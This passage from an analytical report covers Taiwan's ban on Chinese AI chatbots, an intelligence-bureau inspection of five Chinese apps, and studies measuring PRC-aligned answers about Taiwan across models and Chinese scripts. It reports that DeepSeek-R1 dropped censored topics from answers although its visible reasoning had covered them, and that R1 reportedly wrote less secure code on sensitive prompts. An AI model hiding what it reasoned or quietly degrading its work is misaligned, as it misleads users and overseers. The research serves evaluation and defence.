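| Keeping confidential material out of all outside chatbots | Reduced | Unchanged |
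| Running DeepSeek on the agency's own computers | Largely removed | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek on Taiwanese material | Depends on where the model runs | Possibly reduced |
| Running TAIDE on the agency's own computers | Largely removed | Probably lower |

Taiwanese officials were already barred from entering confidential material into generative AI tools from any country. The July 2026 guidance warns agencies not to relax this rule merely because a supplier promises to retain no data. If everyone obeyed the rule, the ban on DeepSeek would add little protection for secrets. The ban would still help when someone was careless, and it would keep PRC companies from piecing together an agency's work from many individually harmless questions.

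The two risks can also overlap. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports that the American security company CrowdStrike found R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. If the downloaded model behaves the same way, an agency that used it for programming could end up with vulnerable software even though no data had left the agency.

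### The National Security Bureau's inspection

In November 2025 the NSB, Taiwan's top intelligence agency, published the results of an inspection of five Chinese AI apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. It conducted the inspection with the Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau and the police's Criminal Investigation Bureau.

The inspectors judged the apps' security by MODA's standard for mobile applications, using 15 indicators that covered personal data collection, excessive permissions, data transmission and sharing, system information extraction, and access to biometric data. The Taipei Times reported that DeepSeek, which the premier had singled out in February, had the fewest violations with eight, followed by Yiyan with nine, Doubao and Yuanbao with 10 each, and Tongyi with 11. All five apps requested the user's location, collected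 screenshots and device details, and forced users to accept unreasonable privacy terms.

The inspectors assessed the apps' answers using ten indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center. They found that the apps tended to follow Beijing's position on Taiwan and the South China Sea, and avoided terms such as "democracy", "human rights" and "Tiananmen Square Massacre". They also found that the apps easily produced inflammatory or defamatory material and could execute code remotely "under certain circumstances", though these circumstances aren't explained in the press accounts.

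The NSB's examples of disinformation include an app's output that the Chinese central government currently governs Taiwan, which is false because the PRC has never governed the island. Another example, "Taiwan is not a country", is a position on a disputed question. A chatbot that states this position as fact is PRC-aligned, but a test needs to count such answers separately from factual errors.

The published accounts omit the questions, the script in which the inspectors wrote them, the versions of the apps, and each app's results on the ten content indicators. They also give no results for ChatGPT or any other non-Chinese app. Many apps ask for a user's location, so without that comparison the scores can't show whether Chinese chatbots are more intrusive than others. The security half of the inspection reveals little about downloaded weights, which can be run without the company's app.

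News reports differed on what the findings meant for civil servants. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) said that the public sector had not banned the other four apps. Four days later Isabel Hou (Hou Yi-hsiu), who had criticised TAIDE and was by then deputy minister of digital affairs, told legislators that all government agencies prohibited Chinese-developed AI applications, according to the Taipei Times. The 2020 letter supports her account.

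### Country of origin or tested behaviour

Alex Tsai, a former KMT policy director, called the ban on DeepSeek "foolish beyond description". An opinion piece in the Taipei Times responded that other countries had followed Taiwan, and took this as proof that Taiwan was right. South Korea and Australia blocked DeepSeek on government devices, Italy's privacy regulator ordered a nationwide block, and NASA and the US Navy barred their staff from using the chatbot, as Lim (2025) reported in *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*. Their decisions show that the concern was widespread, but they don't prove that the ban was right.

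A more serious objection is that officials should judge a product by how it behaves. MODA banned DeepSeek before announcing a plan to evaluate it, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). The American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan later asked for clearer criteria in the review regulations, a chance for affected companies to be heard and a transition of at least six months. In its published replies, MODA refused the transition, saying the regulations only wrote existing practice into law. It answered the request for a hearing by saying that the regulations covered the government's internal management and did not restrict private companies, which could still use the ordinary routes of appeal where these applied.

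Officials had debated the same issue in 2023. The Taipei Times reported that Lee Chung-hsien, an engineering professor, wanted the Act to ban Chinese products explicitly, while Audrey Tang, then digital minister, defended a risk-based draft. The final arrangement is a compromise because the Act defines products by risk, but the regulations give MODA a shortcut for Chinese brands.

Origin is a sensible test for the data risk. A company's legal duties to the PRC depend largely on where it is registered and operates, and inspecting an app can't show what happens to data on a server in China. Origin is a much poorer guide to the content risk. CKIP-Llama came from Taiwan's own national academy, so users would have had no reason to suspect its answers based on its brand.

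The same gap could recur. MODA's regulations don't treat a product as a mainland brand merely because some of its parts come from China. They don't specify whether a model's weights count as a part, so a Taiwanese company's chatbot built on DeepSeek might avoid the automatic ban. Agencies can still report it for a full review, but someone would first have to notice that it uses DeepSeek.

### Researchers and private users

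Lee Yen-hsiu, a KMT legislator, complained that MODA had not explained the ban adequately and warned that such broad restrictions could harm academic research and students' learning. The approval route reduces the harm for some researchers more than others. A team studying DeepSeek's censorship can easily show that no other product will do, but this is much harder for a team that wants a cheap and capable model, because other open-weight models exist.

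Ito and Takaguchi, by contrast, think developers should continue fine-tuning Chinese models, though they also think the models' political slant could be a serious problem in uses such as journalism and education. A rule based on this view would allow DeepSeek to be used for analysing measurements in a public laboratory but not for teaching history. Someone would have to assess each use, however, whereas a ban by brand is easy to apply.

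Private use is the larger gap, and the government has so far relied on warnings to address it. Huang and Lu report in *Chinese AI Models Present Security Concerns, Say Taiwan Authorities* that Chinese chatbots are gaining users in Taiwan, but it is unclear how many people use them. Asked in November 2025 about a wider ban, Hou called it "an option to be considered within the scope of legal authority".

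The content risk is probably greater among these users than in government offices. Civil servants are unlikely to rely on a chatbot to learn who governs Taiwan, but pupils may well use one to study history. In February 2025, before joining the ministry, Hou warned the ruling Democratic Progressive Party that China was influencing values around the world through its AI services. The restrictions on official use do little to limit that influence. A general ban would do more, but the government would then be deciding which chatbots adults may use, which would be awkward because censorship is one of its complaints about DeepSeek.

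## What tests show about models' answers on Taiwan

Taiwan's ban on Chinese AI products rests partly on the idea that a developer's country indicates how its models will answer. Researchers have tested this by asking models from several countries the same questions. Their results also bear on where PRC-aligned answers come from and whether Taiwan could prevent them more cheaply than by building its own model.

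### Whether the developer's country predicts the answers

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) is the broadest comparison. Ko, who teaches at National Taiwan University and sits in Taiwan's legislature for the KMT, put ten questions to 17 models in February 2026, in Traditional Chinese and in English. He adapted the questions from the Taiwan Sovereignty Benchmark, an existing Chinese-language test. They include "Is Taiwan a country?", "Who is the President of Taiwan?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?"

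An answer passes if it avoids the PRC's stock phrases, such as "inalienable part of China", doesn't evade the question, and acknowledges that the ROC (Taiwan) is sovereign and governs itself. A reviewer decides on phrases that could be innocent. Passing therefore means taking the ROC's side, and a low score can reflect evasiveness as well as PRC alignment. These are some of the scores out of ten:

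| Model | Developer | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI (US) | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 9 | 10 |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek (PRC) | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba (PRC) | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI (PRC) | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | Alibaba (PRC) | 0 | 0 |

On this evidence, the developer's country is a good predictor of a model's answers. The paper's headline claim, however, is that 15 of the 17 models answered differently in Chinese and English. In its own results, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored the same in both languages, so at most 12 models differed. The figure of 15 seems to count every model that didn't get a perfect score in both languages.

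Ko also suggests that Chinese developers deliberately tuned their models to spread PRC narratives abroad, because some of the models did worse in English. His most striking example is DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. He used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where the two verdicts differ. The split most favourable to his claim is four questions passed only in Chinese and none passed only in English. If language made no difference, each of those four would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all four going the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. The paper's approximate formula gives about 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is unreliable with only four questions. DeepSeek Chat also had the largest gap of the 17 models, and in a group that size one was bound to look unusual.

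Another version of the paper reports one pass in each language for DeepSeek Chat and concludes the opposite, that Chinese developers apply the same restrictions to everyone. It also reports seven passes in each language for GPT-5.2 instead of ten. Scores this unstable can separate the best models from the worst, but they can't support a claim about anyone's intentions.

Models from the same country can also fail in different ways. Tseng gave five commercial models 200 prompts in Traditional Chinese and recorded whether each model addressed the question. The two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, differed from each other more than any other pair did. DeepSeek addressed only about 10% of the questions on sovereignty but behaved much like the American models on everything else. Kimi's service blocked 7% of all prompts before the model could answer, including four of the 50 neutral factual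 questions about ROC institutions.

An older study, Lin and Fan's 2024 conference paper *Unveiling Language-Driven Political Stances in Large Language Models*, tested whether eight small open-weight models, three of them Taiwanese, agreed with 20 statements about China and cross-strait relations. Lin and Fan concluded that most models reflect the stance of the country where they were developed. Alibaba's Qwen2 sided with Beijing in 45% to 75% of its answers, depending on the language, compared with 10% to 15% for Meta's Llama 3.1. Two of the Taiwanese models stayed at 20% or below. The third, TAIDE-LX-7B, which the government released in April 2024, sided with Beijing in 40% of its answers in Traditional Chinese, 45% in Simplified Chinese and 55% in English. Yi-1.5, from a Chinese company, did so less often than TAIDE in all three.

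The percentages stand for 8, 9 and 11 answers out of 20, and choosing at random between two answers would average 10. TAIDE may therefore have had no steady view at all, rather than one at odds with the Taiwanese values it is meant to reflect. It also returned a blank to the English prompt until Lin and Fan deleted the last line, which suggests that it had trouble with the format. The comparison with Llama 3.1 doesn't isolate the effect of TAIDE's training either, because this version of TAIDE was built on Llama 2.

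Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the later TAIDE models, including the current ones based on Gemma. Former digital minister Audrey Tang has said, according to a transcript on SayIt, that testers of government-sponsored models tried to provoke PRC-style answers, but TAIDE's developers don't appear to have published the results.

### How the script changes the answers

The February study used only one of the two Chinese scripts. In October, *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared both. It followed a design by S. N. Hsiao, who had found that commercial models moved towards the PRC's position when the same statement appeared in Simplified characters.

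The test uses 16 pairs of opposing statements, such as "Taiwan is not under the jurisdiction of the People's Republic of China" and "Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic of China". The researcher presents each statement separately in three phrasings, asks the model for only a yes or no, and measures the probability of a yes. Each pair's score is the probability of a yes to the ROC-side statement minus the probability of a yes to the PRC-side one, and Hsiao's Index S is the average over all the pairs. A model that always affirms the ROC side and rejects the PRC side scores +1, one that does the reverse scores −1, and one that doesn't distinguish between them scores 0. The subtraction also cancels out much of any general tendency to say yes.

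Ko took 14 of the 16 pairs from Hsiao and added two. Software converted the Traditional Chinese statements character by character, so the Simplified versions have the same wording. The unedited models scored as follows:

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt (NVIDIA, US) | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba, PRC) | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |

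The developer still matters, since NVIDIA's model scores well above Qwen in every column. But the script gap, the difference between the Traditional and Simplified scores, is 0.53 for NVIDIA's model, almost as large as the difference between the two models in Traditional Chinese. The American model questioned in Simplified characters is only slightly closer to the ROC's position than the Chinese one in Traditional. On the pair about jurisdiction, NVIDIA's model went from +0.75 in Traditional Chinese to −0.84 in Simplified.

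General weakness in Simplified Chinese can't explain this. Ko included three control pairs about other countries, such as one on whether South Korea belongs to North Korea. Both models scored at least +0.92 on these in every script, with a gap of no more than 0.02. The main limitation is that he tested only two model families, both heavily compressed to run on a home computer, and the compression may have affected their answers.

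The same effect seems to appear elsewhere. Ko cites a result from the developers of the original benchmark, in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed all ten questions in Traditional Chinese but only one in Simplified. Testing only in Traditional characters would have revealed no failures.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, found more signs of PRC propaganda in models' answers in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional, even when the questions left out names and places. The team, from Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, based the questions on 1,200 news stories, put them to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and used GPT-4o to check the answers for propaganda. GPT-4o flagged 6.8% of DeepSeek's answers in Simplified Chinese, 2.4% in Traditional and 0.1% in English. The figures for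 o3-mini-high were 4.8%, 1.6% and 0.2%. Both models' rates were about three times as high in Simplified Chinese as in Traditional, while DeepSeek's rates in either script were about one and a half times those of o3-mini-high. Only DeepSeek gave answers that GPT-4o flagged as hostile to the United States.

These models are from early 2025, and the threshold for propaganda was low. An answer needed to score only one out of three on any of five criteria. An OpenAI model translated the questions from Traditional into Simplified Chinese, so the vocabulary may have changed along with the characters.

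### Training text or deliberate tuning

A model may give PRC-aligned answers because it picked up the slant from its training text without anyone intending it, or because its developers trained it to give approved answers, as PRC rules encourage them to.

The script gap in NVIDIA's model is easier to explain by its training text. A model predicts the next token partly from the form of the characters before it. If most of the Simplified text about Taiwan in the training data came from PRC writers, a question in Simplified characters makes the model more likely to answer in words a PRC writer would use, even when the question doesn't mention Beijing.

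To see whether the web has this pattern, Ko sampled 740,000 Chinese documents from FineWeb-2, an open collection that developers use for pre-training. Simplified documents outnumbered Traditional ones by more than five to one. Among documents that mentioned Taiwan, the ratio was two to one. In this group, PRC expressions such as "Taiwan authorities" appeared in 14.5% of the Simplified documents and 3.9% of the Traditional ones. Terms that treat the ROC as a state, such as the name of its legislature, appeared in 4.5% of the Simplified documents and 11.4% of the Traditional ones. The contrast was nearly the same when he compared only pages with the same kind of web address, such as those ending in .com.

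Most of the documents contained none of these terms, and FineWeb-2 is not the training data of either model. NVIDIA's model could also have acquired some of its slant during fine-tuning, because its documentation lists fine-tuning data that NVIDIA generated with Qwen and other Chinese models. The documentation doesn't show that any of this data concerned Taiwan.

Script also affects answers to non-political questions. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to name 110 everyday things from their definitions. Each thing, such as a computer mouse, has different names in Taiwan and on the mainland. All but one model were right more often in Simplified Chinese. When asked in Traditional Chinese, they more often gave the mainland word, sometimes in Traditional characters. The researchers attribute this partly to a scarcity of Taiwanese terms in the training data.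 But most models preferred Taiwanese names when choosing job candidates by name alone, so biases related to script and region don't always favour the PRC.

If this account is right, writing to CKIP-Llama in Traditional characters, as Taiwanese users did, should have pulled its answers towards Taiwanese sources. But the researcher had converted his Simplified fine-tuning data into Traditional characters, so the model would have learned to associate PRC content with the script that normally indicates a Taiwanese writer. Converting the data might therefore have done more harm than leaving it in Simplified characters. This is an inference, since nobody has trained the model both ways and compared the results. It also doesn't account for what the model had already learned from Atom-7B.

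Deliberate tuning explains some of the Chinese models' behavior better than web text does. In Ko's October test, the unedited Qwen called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", or words to that effect, in 166 of 243 open answers, nearly always at the beginning. NVIDIA's model used the phrase 25 times and hardly ever as an opening. Web text alone would be unlikely to make a model start its answers with the same formula so regularly.

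Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found more direct evidence in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it in Chinese about 646 topics on which the PRC authorities had censored articles. For 72 of them, the reasoning included words from the topic but the final answer included none. A lack of training text can't explain these omissions, because the model could evidently produce text on these subjects. None of the 20 comparison topics showed the same omission. Few of the 646 topics concerned Taiwan, but Tseng's finding that DeepSeek V3.2 stopped addressing questions only when they were about sovereignty fits the same pattern.

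A developer in Taiwan can avoid Chinese companies' tuning by choosing an American base model, as TAIDE's team does. The slant in the training text is harder to avoid, because American companies train on the same Chinese-language web.

### Cheaper remedies than a national model

The easiest remedy is a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's question. Ko wrote a four-sentence prompt telling the model that it was the assistant of a user in Taiwan and that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state. The prompt added that Taiwan's people elect its president and legislature and that the PRC has not governed it since 1949. The model could explain Beijing's claims but not state them as fact, and it was to reply in Traditional Chinese, or in English if the question was in English.

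He tried the prompt only on a copy of Qwen that other developers had altered to stop it refusing questions. Removing the refusals had not removed the PRC-aligned stance. With the prompt, this copy's scores rose from +0.20 to +0.97 in Traditional Chinese, from −0.15 to +0.95 in Simplified and from +0.20 to +0.93 in English. The gap between the two Chinese scripts almost disappeared.

The prompt practically contains the answers to the test, so the result shows that the model follows instructions, not that its knowledge of Taiwan improved. Its answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown also moved away from the official PRC account, although the prompt doesn't mention the subject. The prompt's few sentences seem to have changed the general point of view of the model's answers. Ko expects that a prompt asserting the opposite would work equally well, but he did not test this. He also did not test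 whether the effect lasts through a long conversation or holds in an essay, where a slant can be less obvious than in a yes-or-no answer.

An agency or school that runs its own chatbot can easily apply this remedy. A sentence in the system prompt saying that the user lives in Taiwan would probably have prevented many of CKIP-Llama's embarrassing answers. The remedy does little for someone who downloads a Chinese company's app, because the company writes the system prompt.

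Another option is to use a good foreign model. GPT-5.2 passed every question in one version of Ko's February test, and foreign models took the top three places in MODA's 2026 test, which included Taiwanese values. No published evidence shows that TAIDE would give a Taiwanese user writing in Traditional Chinese better answers about Taiwan's status than these models do. Its developers could easily run and publish the test needed to make that case.

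Neither remedy helps people who ask about Taiwan in Simplified Chinese, including readers in Singapore and Malaysia. Ko thinks the lasting solution is more Taiwanese text in the data that all developers use. The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, already directs the government to make more data available for AI and to ensure that the results reflect the nation's cultural diversity. But more text in Traditional characters might raise scores only in that script. If models treat script as a cue to the source, the gap could widen unless developers also add Taiwanese material in Simplified characters.

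### Whose answer counts as neutral

All these scores depend on a judgment about which answers are right. Ko argues that the Taiwan Sovereignty Benchmark favors one side in Taiwan's domestic debate as well as in its dispute with Beijing, and he extends the criticism to his own February study.

Several of the statements use "China" to mean the PRC. Under the ROC's constitution, which many in the KMT take as their starting point, the PRC governs only the "mainland area", and "China" is not its name. Under the scoring rules, an answer also fails if it uses the phrase "one China" without attributing it to Beijing, although an ROC government body declared in 1992 that "one China" meant the Republic of China. The list of evasions includes "I don't have a position", which is arguably the proper reply when someone asks a chatbot whether Taiwan should become independent.

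When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and used the PRC's full name, every model's score rose in every script. In Simplified Chinese, the score of NVIDIA's model rose from +0.05, indistinguishable from zero, to +0.24, clearly on the ROC's side. One likely reason is that PRC writers often state that Taiwan is part of China but seldom say so of the Republic of China, which in their view ended in 1949. The order of the models stayed the same and most of the script gap remained, so Ko's main findings don't depend on the choice of name.

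The scoring rules distorted the results more. He applied the benchmark's keyword lists to his open answers, and an AI assistant read every answer that failed. The lists worked well for the unedited Qwen, where 206 of the 211 failed answers asserted the PRC's position. But 64 of the 89 failed answers from NVIDIA's unedited model did not assert it. Some only reported Beijing's claims, and others failed because they contained the words "part of the People's Republic of China" in a sentence denying that Taiwan is. This casts doubt on some of the February scores too. According to one version of that paper, American models' failed answers in Chinese often refer to "the perspective of the People's Republic of China". Those references may be attribution rather than agreement.

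Ko proposes the ROC constitution as the standard for factual questions, because presidents from both main parties have taken office under it. He concedes that it isn't neutral. The stated purpose of its Additional Articles is to meet the nation's needs "prior to national unification". That wording is closer to the traditional language of his own party than to the Democratic Progressive Party's, and a PRC official would reject the constitution as a standard altogether.

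He would also report opinions and predictions separately from facts, though his own Index S still mixes them. One of its pairs is about whether Taiwan could defend itself against an attack, which is a military forecast. Questions about the date of National Day and who issues Taiwan's passports are easier to score because they concern what happens on the island. "Is Taiwan a country?" has no answer that all sides accept, and a test can record a model's position on it without marking it right or wrong.
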